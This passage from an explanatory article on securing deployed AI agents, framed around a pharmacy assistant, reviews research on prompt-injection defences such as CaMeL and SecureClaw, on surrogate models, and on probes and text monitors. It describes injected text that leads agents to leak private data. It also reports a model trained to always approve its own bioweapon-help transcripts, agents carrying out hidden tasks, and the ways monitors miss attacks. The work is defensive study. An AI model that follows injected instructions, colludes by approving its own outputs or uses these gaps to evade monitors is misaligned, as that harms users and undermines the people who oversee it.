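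- A limit of one email per session has the same weakness, unless the agent sends its planned email before it reads anything untrusted.
- Marking untrusted text so that the model knows to distrust it guarantees nothing, because some possible model would ignore any marking.

In one of these agents, tags like CaMeL's kept the data safe whatever the quarantined model did, but only because the policy refused every reply, including the honest one. In another, private data leaked even though every message passed the policy. The plan sent one of two harmless messages depending on the quarantined model's answer, and the choice between them revealed the data. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related gap. CaMeL adds no tag when the program skips a branch, although skipping it can also reveal information.

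### The cost in finished work

Designs like these are safer because they can do less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write in a 2025 paper, which Willison quotes, that such patterns are designed to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. CaMeL is also limited because its planning model has to write code for data it cannot see.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran CaMeL and their own system with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using agents on which DataFilter did well.

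| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

In Ma and Schmid's test with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but lost more than half of the useful work. A deployer would probably lose less today. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Ma and Schmid had to adapt CaMeL to their own test setup to compare it with a system they were promoting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss in CaMeL's original AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest.

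Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents share. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so refusals under a real policy would lower the completion rate further.

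SecureClaw probably costs less because it keeps the ordinary tool loop and limits what the agent can do inside it. When the agent fetches an invoice, a gateway keeps the document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. To email the invoice, the agent has to submit a request. A policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient. A separate program then checks that nothing has changed since the approval, replaces the reference number with the document, and sends it.

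Ma and Schmid also tested SecureClaw with five models on a benchmark of 2,000 attacks. No attack succeeded against any model, while the share of tasks completed ranged from 83.6% to 94.2%. This is the pattern to expect from a control that doesn't depend on the model, because changing the model should affect how much work gets done but not whether attacks succeed.

After a refusal, SecureClaw gives the agent a fixed hint, such as to save a draft and ask for approval. In a sample of 50 tasks, these hints raised the completion rate from 70% to 86% without letting any attack through. Fixed wording also helps protect private data, which some agents in Dongol's examples leak through the details of their refusals.

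### Agents that call other agents, and agents that click

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. A coordinating agent often hands parts of a task to other agents, and each treats the message it receives as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. The coordinator's message to the notification agent included untrusted text from a database. The notification agent treated that text as part of its instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

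Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. They compared it with CaMeL on each agent, using a multi-agent form of AgentDojo with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without a defence were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so this benchmark cannot measure what the defence adds to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still succeed.

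Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write plans with a branch for each likely situation. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds, and 28% with one attempt.

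Policies also have little information for telling safe clicks from harmful ones here, since a click on a given point might log the user in or delete her files. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on a page could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan, and the extra checks they added did not reliably prevent this.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the plan before any of it runs. It maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. For example, a security team might require approval before its assistant disconnects a computer from the network. If a path lacks the approval step, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and shows the planning model the faulty path so that the model can repair it. Because CaMeLoT checks the whole plan, it can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, which a check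 on single actions cannot do. However, it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### When a model checks the actions

Many of an assistant's mistakes, such as picking the wrong tool or skipping a step, break no rule that code can test. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can catch such mistakes before a tool runs. Their benchmark has 580 scenarios from six kinds of work, such as customer service and finance. In 182 of them, they altered what the tools return, for example by adding errors, leaving out data or planting instructions. An agent passes only if it gives a correct answer and makes the expected tool calls.

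They ran six models on three commercial or widely used agent platforms. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 74.8 out of 100. Its scores fell from 82.3 on tasks with one round of tool calls to 51.2 on tasks with seven. Changing the platform made little difference.

Naik and colleagues then compared two remedies. One added safety instructions to the system prompt. The other checked for invalid arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls before each tool call. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could try again twice. If the call still failed, the software blocked it and alerted a person. The table gives the change in score, in points, for the four models with published figures for both remedies.

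| | Safety instructions | Checks before each call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The checks also beat the instructions on the other two models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek gained the most from the checks and GPT-5.2 Pro gained the least. On one platform, without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. The checks turned 30 of the failures into passes and only 2 of the passes into failures.

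These scores measure whether the agent did its job correctly, not how many attacks the checks stopped. A missing customer number and a planted instruction each count as one failed scenario. The checks are carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than by fixed rules. The same model helped write the scenarios and judged the results, so it may favour behaviour it would itself produce. Its judgements matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three platforms, though they built the checks into a competitor's.

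The result supports checking tool calls for ordinary mistakes, but it gives deployers little reason to expect security from such checks. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a harder kind of judgement by keeping the user's instruction harmless but changing the computer's state so that an agent could do harm while following it. The best checker model they tried classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions correctly, but accuracy was substantially lower on actions from runs where the computer's state had been changed.

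A deployer also can't use logs recorded without a check to predict how the check will perform. Ray points out that an agent may try something else when the check blocks its action, which changes the actions the check later evaluates. The pharmacy therefore needs to measure missed attacks and false alarms with the check switched on.

### Harm that breaks no rule

If the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, it calls no tool, so no policy runs. The pharmacy therefore still needs a filter on the assistant's answers. CaMeL does not remove this need, because a planted sentence on a web page can distort the quarantined model's summary, which the customer may then read. In Ma and Schmid's results on a benchmark of data leaks, SecureClaw cut the share of scenarios with a leak from 94% to 3%, but in 15 of the 16 scenarios that still leaked, the leak was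 in the agent's final answer.

An agent can also do harm with actions that the policy allows, as happened in all four attacks that got past SecureClaw on AgentDojo. In three of them, the policy allowed the type of action, but the attacker had chosen whom it involved. A repeat order for tablets can match the customer's prescription, go to the right address, and still harm her if her doctor told her yesterday to stop taking them.

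The policy itself may be wrong. The pharmacy has to list every tool that can change something or send data out, because a single missing tool gives the model a way around all the checks. It also has to mark which data is sensitive. When Ma and Schmid deliberately left some sensitive fields unmarked, leaks increased. Marking too many fields did little harm in the range they tested.

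## How well an open model stands in for a closed one

The pharmacy's checks on orders work the same way whichever model it uses, but a protective instruction tuned on a surrogate helps only if the closed model reacts to it as the surrogate did. The pharmacy therefore needs to know how similar the two models are, and in what respects.

Chlenski and colleagues have made the most direct measurement so far. For each pair of models, they check whether both give the same answers with similar confidence and whether the same parts of the input drive those answers.

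### What log-probabilities reveal about the inside

Before a language model picks its next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, *z*, often several thousand long. It also holds a fixed list of the same length, *u*, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product *z*·*u*, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The model then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary, which gives the probabilities. In logarithms,

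log P(token) = *z*·*u* − *C*,

where *C* is the logarithm of that total. An outsider can't calculate *C*, because the API returns probabilities for only a few tokens. But *C* is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P("true") − log P("false") = *z*·(*u*"true" − *u*"false") = *z*·*v*.

If "true" scores 5, "false" scores 2 and *C* is 5.1, the API returns −0.1 and −3.1. These differ by 3, as do the hidden scores.

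This difference is called the *log-odds*, and it is a linear function of the model's last internal state. The vector *v* is fixed for a given model and pair of answers, so if a change to the prompt moves the state by Δ*z*, the log-odds change by Δ*z*·*v*. An outsider can therefore see one effect of an internal change without seeing the change itself. But the log-odds reflect movement only along the direction that separates "true" from "false", so two models can match in that direction and still differ in thousands of others.

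Chlenski and colleagues define two measures on this basis, each a squared correlation between a surrogate and a target:

- *Prediction fidelity* is r² between the two models' log-odds across a set of prompts.
- *Attribution fidelity* is r² between the changes in their log-odds when one sentence at a time is deleted from the prompts.

An r² of 1 means a straight-line formula converts one model's numbers into the other's, and an r² of 0 means no such formula helps. Suppose two models are given a leaflet and both answer that a cold remedy is unsafe with blood-pressure tablets. Deleting the sentence on decongestants changes one model's log-odds by 6 but barely changes the other's, because the second model relied on a general warning further down. This difference would lower their attribution fidelity even though their answers agree.

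A squared correlation (r²) does not depend on scale. On the main test, GPT-4.1's log-odds exceeded 30 in magnitude, while those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed under 10. Two models with a perfect r² could still need very different thresholds, so a threshold that works on the surrogate has to be set again on the closed model.

### Same answers, partly for the same reasons

The main test used BoolQ, a public set of true-or-false questions that each come with a short passage. Chlenski and colleagues took 3,270 of them and made 27,516 single-sentence deletions. They ran five open models themselves (four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the small Llama) and used six more through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three large Llama models. They count all six as closed, but anyone can download the Llamas, so half of the 30 "open-to-closed" pairs have a target that isn't closed.

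The table gives the median over those 30 pairs, for all the questions and then for narrower groups.

| Questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

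Holding the correct answer fixed removes most of the gap in the top row, where models appear to agree much more on answers than on reasons. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity is 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among those whose answer is "true" and 0.35 among the rest. Fidelity drops because the two models' log-odds, when plotted, form two clusters, one for each answer. Any two competent models will produce a high correlation just by putting most questions in the right cluster. Within a cluster, the comparison measures only how closely their degrees of confidence match.

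The order reverses in the bottom two rows. Narrowing a sample usually lowers a correlation, so the 0.188 and 0.150 partly reflect the smaller range of log-odds. But attribution fidelity rises in the same rows. When both models are right, they agree moderately well on which sentences matter, but their confidence levels correlate weakly. In an earlier abstract on the ICML conference website, Chlenski and colleagues wrote, without qualification, that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The later version of the paper limits this claim to the pooled figures, which fits the evidence better.

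Attribution fidelity is still well short of 1, and random variation in the APIs' replies doesn't explain the shortfall. Repeat runs of the same closed model differ a little, which caps the attainable figure, but the lowest cap for any pair is 0.913. The models do respond to the evidence in partly similar ways, and their agreement is not just a result of how the prompts are laid out. To test this, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in questions where both models had given the same answers as before. Over all pairs of models, r² was 0.175 after shuffling, compared with 0.451 for the real data. For sentences in the passage, it was 0.017, compared with 0.404.

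Open and closed models share much less of the detail. With single words deleted, the open-to-closed median falls from 0.404 to 0.130. The figures also depend on the task. On WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank with one of two options, median prediction fidelity between open and closed models was 0.198 and attribution fidelity was 0.128.

Choosing an open model from the same family as the closed one helps only slightly. On BoolQ, attribution fidelity was 0.489 within a family and 0.439 across families, while prediction fidelity was a little higher across families. Ranking candidates by prediction fidelity is a better way to pick a surrogate, because pairs that scored high on it nearly always scored high on attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

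### When the surrogate's explanation holds

Fidelity varies widely between questions, and the surrogate's own behavior can help predict which questions it explains well. Chlenski and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of questions where it depended on one most strongly, the most influential sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other two-thirds. In the top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time, so part of the agreement is simple word matching.

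Qwen's confidence was no use as a guide. A model can be very sure of an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

The method also works much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones. A passage usually states a true answer in one place, but a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. At the pharmacy, there would often be no sentence to point to, for example when the assistant tells a customer that a leaflet contains no warning about grapefruit juice.

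These results come from classification, where the model picks from a short list of labels, but most of an assistant's work is open-ended text. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Claude and GPT-5 are missing because they don't provide log-probabilities, and a deployer using GPT-6 Astra couldn't run the test either. Asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers is a poor substitute. At log-odds of 10, the less likely answer appears about once in 22,000 tries, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly all give the same answer.

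Even where the APIs provide log-probabilities, they list only the top 19 tokens, so a label is missing when the model is nearly certain of the other one. The comparison therefore leaves out the deletions on which the closed model is most confident. For pairs that include GPT-4.1, about a quarter of the deletions are missing.

### Why attention is a poor guide

With an open model, an outsider can also look at *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Researchers often display these weights as a map of what the model "looked at". Attention patterns are very similar from model to model, with a median r² of 0.904 for average attention among the five open models. It would be useful if an auditor could learn what drives the closed model from the surrogate's attention.

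When Chlenski and colleagues used an open model's attention to predict a closed model's attributions, the median r² was 0.001.

Part of the reason is that attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". They are somewhat better at predicting the size of the push, explaining about 20% of the variation across all sentences and 12–14% within the passage. The first figure is higher partly because it includes the question, which generally gets the most attention and has the largest effect.

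The rest of the explanation lies in how an internal change affects an answer. The change in log-odds is a product,

Δ*z*·*v* = (size of Δ*z*) × (size of *v*) × cos(angle between them),

so a large change at right angles to *v* has no effect. Open models agree closely on how far a deletion moves the internal state (0.843) and much less on the angle (0.201). Even the high figure is partly a matter of layout. Deleting an instruction from the system prompt moves the state a long way in every model, though it hardly alters the answer, and shuffling among sentences with the same role and position still leaves 0.681. Within the passage, agreement on size drops to 0.599.

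Similar internal patterns can therefore come from the shared format of the prompts. An auditor who uses a surrogate's attention map to explain a closed model's answer has almost no evidence for that explanation.

### Internal states that no prompt reaches

White-box access also allows *steering*: adding a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs. Researchers have found vectors that make open models refuse more or less often. An outsider might hope to find such a vector on a surrogate and then write a prompt that has the same effect on the closed model. They might also fear that an attacker could do this.

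Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly, even on the same model. The argument has three steps:

1. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the prompts can be listed. They produce a scattering of separate points in the continuous space of possible activations.
2. The distance between a steered state and the state that some prompt produces is a very smooth function of the model's weights (a real-analytic function, in mathematical terms). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere.
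3. Training starts from random weights, and ordinary training preserves the property. The chance of an exact match is therefore zero.

The proof covers random vectors and vectors made the usual way, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. A vector built to force a match at one token does not produce a match at the next.

The theorem covers only exact matches, so on its own it has little practical importance. It applies even to a vector too small to change any word of the output. A prompt could still come close to a steered state, and quite different states can lead to the same text. The theory also doesn't cover rounding on real hardware, although a test on one heavily rounded model gave the same result.

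The experiments are more informative, though small. They used three open models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and ten prompts for each kind of steering. An algorithm that works backwards from activations recovered the original prompts when the activations were natural. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When Mishra and colleagues forced it to choose the nearest available tokens, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour. Longer prompts that changed the model's behaviour in the same direction as steering moved the activations further from the steered state, so prompting and steering produced similar behaviour through different activations.

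So a failure produced by steering a surrogate is poor evidence that the pharmacy's customers could cause the same failure by typing. A protective effect found by steering is equally poor evidence that a system prompt could produce the same effect.

### Probes that move between models

Probes don't normally transfer at all, since a probe is a formula over one model's activations and the same position in another model's list of numbers means something else. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get round this by describing each text through its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They run the anchors through the model, usually 300 of them, and for any new text *x* they calculate

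angle to anchor *i* = arccos[ *g*(*x*)·*g*(*a*ᵢ) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*ᵢ)‖) ],

where *g* joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list. The result is 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If two models both place a question about overdoses near the same anchors, a probe trained on one model's angles can read the other's.

The table shows how well the probes separate the two classes in each task, measured as the percentage of random pairs (one example from each class) that they rank correctly. Guessing gives 50. For models in the original pool, the first column gives results with a probe trained on the model itself, and the second with a probe borrowed from another model in the pool. The remaining columns give results for borrowed probes on models outside the pool. The maths task had its own pool, which included OLMo 3 and Gemma 3, so the averages in that row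 include their results.

| | Own probe | Borrowed probe | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in a trivia question | 93.7 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 72.6 | 66.9 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 57.5 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 81.8 | 78.0 | in pool | in pool | 52.4 |

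Within the pool, borrowed probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance performance in each kind of task. Outside it, the safety probes often transferred poorly, although the trivia probes still transferred well. The BeaverTails figures are unreliable because the newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1–5% of the prompts, so a test set of 200 would contain two to ten unsafe answers. The failure on maths is clearer, because a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 78.5, so the model contained information that the borrowed probe missed. Losses were also larger at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, which is closer to how a deployer would use a probe.

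The pharmacy can't use this method on a closed model. The method needs no labelled examples from the target, but it does need the target's activations for every anchor and then for every message it monitors, and only the provider has those. An outsider could develop a probe on open models and give it to the provider to run. The provider would have to cooperate, but could keep its weights private.

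An open model doesn't have to resemble a closed one to be useful for checking its text, as long as it reads that text well. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh (2026) has a small open model read text that another model has already written, and looks for signs of invented facts in the open model's activations. Seven open models, the largest eighteen times the size of the smallest, scored within 2.3 percentage points of one another in this role. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) uses a similar method to detect machine-written text. Its scorer, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, did only 3 to 7 points worse on text from closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, than on text from open ones. Neither method shows why the closed model wrote what it did.

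### Training a surrogate to imitate

If no open model is similar enough, an outsider can try to make one. The basic procedure, described in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), is to collect a closed model's answers through its API and train another model to produce the same ones. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". Providers' terms may forbid it.

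Student models copy their teachers less faithfully than their test scores suggest. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often a student's top answer matched its teacher's, mostly for students of the same design as the teacher, and the rate was always below 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' answers more like the teacher's, but that this similarity was only weakly related to how well the students performed. A surrogate can thus do as well as the closed model on a benchmark without being a close copy. The survey *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that the two may also differ in how reliable their confidence is, which matters to anyone who sets a threshold on the surrogate's scores.

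A model's safety behaviour can change separately from its ability. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can match its teacher on ordinary tasks and still be less truthful or judge ethical questions differently. They trained several small students further to correct this. On students of GPT-2, the extra training improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9%, while the standard measure of text prediction changed by less than 2%. A deployer who checked only the standard measure would hardly have noticed a difference between the original and repaired students.

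*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) is the most relevant case for a pharmacy. It trained a surrogate on the answers of Meditron, a medical model that it treated as closed. With more training data, the surrogate became more like Meditron by the usual measures of similarity, but it also produced more unsafe answers. The paper attributes the increase in unsafe answers to training data that taught medical skill without any examples of safe behaviour.

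Training an open model to imitate another model can also make their failures more similar. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that open models trained to imitate another model's harmless answers became internally more similar to it (from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1, in the pair that changed most) and shared more of its weaknesses. This is bad for providers, but it would make the imitating model a better surrogate for testing a wrapper. Nobody has shown how far this effect holds for today's closed models, and the Meditron result shows that a surrogate can gain failures of its own in the process.

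Some traits may not carry over at all. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's quirk, such as a fondness for owls, from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that the two models must share a base model for this to happen, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports only that the effect is most consistent when they do. An outsider who imitates a closed model almost never has its base model, so traits that the closed model's answers don't display are the least likely to reach the surrogate.

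### Matching answers and matching failures

A wrapper is needed for the inputs on which the closed model goes wrong, but a surrogate is least informative on those inputs. Chlenski and colleagues examined questions that a closed model got wrong, within the third of questions where Qwen's explanations were most reliable. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer, its most important sentence matched the closed model's 66–80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly, the match rate was 40–49%, no better than on the remaining questions.

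Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. A strong open model of late 2026 may therefore be a better stand-in for a closed one than the models that Chlenski and colleagues tested.

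But the 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong. A deployer needs to know how many of the closed model's failures the surrogate has too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models fail on the same input:

shared failures = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. In their tests of 15 open models on true and false claims, ρ averaged about 0.25 for the models' written verdicts.

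Suppose the surrogate and the closed model each fail on 10% of a set of test prompts, and the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.25. They then fail together on 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or 3.25%, of the prompts, which is about a third of the closed model's failures. A wrapper that stopped every surrogate failure would not have been tested against the other two-thirds.

A weaker surrogate would share more of the closed model's failures, about 64% if it failed on 30% of the prompts and ρ stayed the same. But nearly four in five of its own failures would be ones the closed model doesn't have, and a wrapper tuned to stop those would probably block more harmless requests. The formula also applies only to a fixed set of prompts. An attacker searches for failures that the wrapper missed, so the correlation on ordinary test questions may be a poor guide to them.

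Chlenski and colleagues tested protective instructions more directly. They replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives on 400 questions from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and measured whether two models' log-odds shifted in the same way. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the highest prediction fidelity of any group, 0.84, but the r² between their responses to a new system prompt was only 0.095. Missing log-probabilities make the ANLI figures rough, but the gap is very large, and the r² is more relevant here because a protective instruction works only through the model's response to it. When the researchers tuned a system prompt for one model and moved it to another, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the standard prompt. This fits the uneven results of AEGIS, whose injection-detecting instruction did well on one model it was moved to and badly on another.

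The image denoisers' certified radius shrank when the surrogate was a poor match, but there is no comparable sign of a poor match when an instruction or a filter is tuned on a surrogate. The pharmacy can check roughly by collecting inputs on which the closed model has already failed and running them on the surrogate. If the surrogate fails on 15 of 50, it shares about 30% of the closed model's failures, give or take 13 points, however well the two models agree on other inputs.

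## What a monitor misses when it reads only text

Once its assistant is in service, the pharmacy can monitor only the text of customers' messages, the assistant's answers and the tool calls in between. The provider can also monitor the model's activations and full reasoning. Anyone who knows the right dose can spot a wrong one in the text. The provider's extra access can help more when an answer looks fine but contradicts what the model would otherwise output as true, because the evidence may exist only inside the model.

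### Why a probe is cheap for the provider

A provider can build a probe in three steps:

1. It collects prompts and labels each one harmful or harmless.
2. It runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer, which give a list of numbers *x* for every token.
3. It fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. In the simplest design, the score is the average of *w*·*x* over all tokens, plus *b*.

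When the model is in use, the provider compares each new prompt's score with a threshold. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. If *x* has 4,096 numbers, a probe on one layer has 4,097 adjustable numbers. A guard model such as LlamaGuard-3-8B has about eight billion and has to process the whole text again.

The pharmacy can't monitor the model's activations, even with the portable probes described earlier. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of controls that act while a model runs, found no vendor that offers this through its API.

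### Google's probes for harmful requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models that classified the same prompts by reading the text.

A simple probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average of a huge block of harmless code. The probe that the team selected, which scores every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. The table compares the selected probe with the best text classifier.

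| | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Missed: requests that a model rewrote as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |

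On the paper's combined error rate, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, Flash scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%, but the probe costs over 10,000 times less to run. Kramár and colleagues also tried a combination in which Flash checks only the prompts with middling probe scores. It made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

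For harmful requests, not having a probe mainly costs the pharmacy money, because the request is in the prompt and a text classifier can detect it about as well as a probe could.

### Agents with a hidden task

Misbehaviour by an agent is harder to spot because each action can look like ordinary work. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained probes to detect such misbehaviour. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false, for example because an earlier tool result contradicted it.

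They then ran open models as agents on ordinary computer tasks. In some runs they also told the agent to carry out a hidden task the user had not requested. After each tool call they added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe with "No" filled in as the agent's reply, then with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores. For comparison, they used text monitors, which were language models that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or system prompt, and rated how suspicious each step was from 0 to 100.

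Given one step from after the agent began its hidden task and one innocent step, the best probes ranked the pair correctly 98.7% of the time on one benchmark and 98.0% on the other. The best text monitors did so 97.7% and 97.6% of the time. Probes had a larger advantage at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs in deployment. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

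That gap probably overstates what a provider would gain. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same episodes they used for scoring. The agents' activations also reflected an instruction that the text monitors did not receive, although the probe had to raise no alarm until the agent acted on that instruction. On one benchmark, with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more guilty steps than any probe did, if its refusals count as alarms.

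Those refusals are a problem for any outsider who buys a text monitor through an API. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the monitor, refusals and provider blocks affected about 5% of the innocent steps on two of the agents. If a deployer treats each one as an alarm, the false-alarm rate on those agents can't fall below about 5%, but ignoring them leaves the affected steps unchecked.

The pharmacy could ask the closed model to check its own actions, but that carries a different risk. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) describes a model that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own transcripts when they gave help with biological weapons. It did so even though nothing in those transcripts was labelled as its own. The team trained the model to do this, so the demonstration shows only that such a monitor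 is possible.

### How much of the gain comes from training

Google and FAR.AI trained their probes on thousands of labelled examples, while the text monitors were general models instructed only by a prompt. A probe might therefore do better because of its training rather than its access to activations. Raghav (2026) tested this in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* by adding a text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe.

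In this experiment, one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and has been told never to share it. A second agent keeps asking for the secret, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. Each monitor must predict which call to the model will leak the secret, before the model writes anything. The table shows the share of pairs of calls that each monitor ranked correctly. Both calls in a pair come from the same scenario and round, and guessing would score 50%.

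| | Qwen3-32B, final test | GPT-OSS-20B, development runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 98% | 91% |
| Trained text classifier | 96% | 86% |
| Text monitor without training | 75% | 40% |

On Qwen, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and the untrained monitor caught 10, with similar rates of false alarms. But the trained classifier nearly matched the probe's ranking even though it only weighs which words appear, so most of the probe's lead over the untrained monitor came from training on labelled examples. At the same rate of false alarms, though, the classifier caught fewer leaks than the probe.

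The pharmacy can train a classifier like this on its own logs without help from the provider. It shouldn't expect to reach 96%, though. All six of Raghav's scenarios follow one template, which makes the telltale words easier to learn than they would be in real conversations.

The probe wasn't ready to use as an automatic stop either. Only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks, and it raised at least one alarm in 59% of the episodes where the agent never gave in. It also flagged sharing that the rules allowed, so it seems to detect upcoming disclosures whether or not they are forbidden.

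Other researchers have found little or no benefit from internal access. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite AuditBench, where white-box methods failed to help an automated auditor, and a study by Cooney and colleagues in which probes failed to detect hidden goals. Raghav cites two 2026 studies of agents in which probes did not reliably beat monitors that read text. Weak probes may explain some of these failures, since the FIBS team got good results with its own probes on the models from Cooney's study.

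### The reasoning that customers don't see

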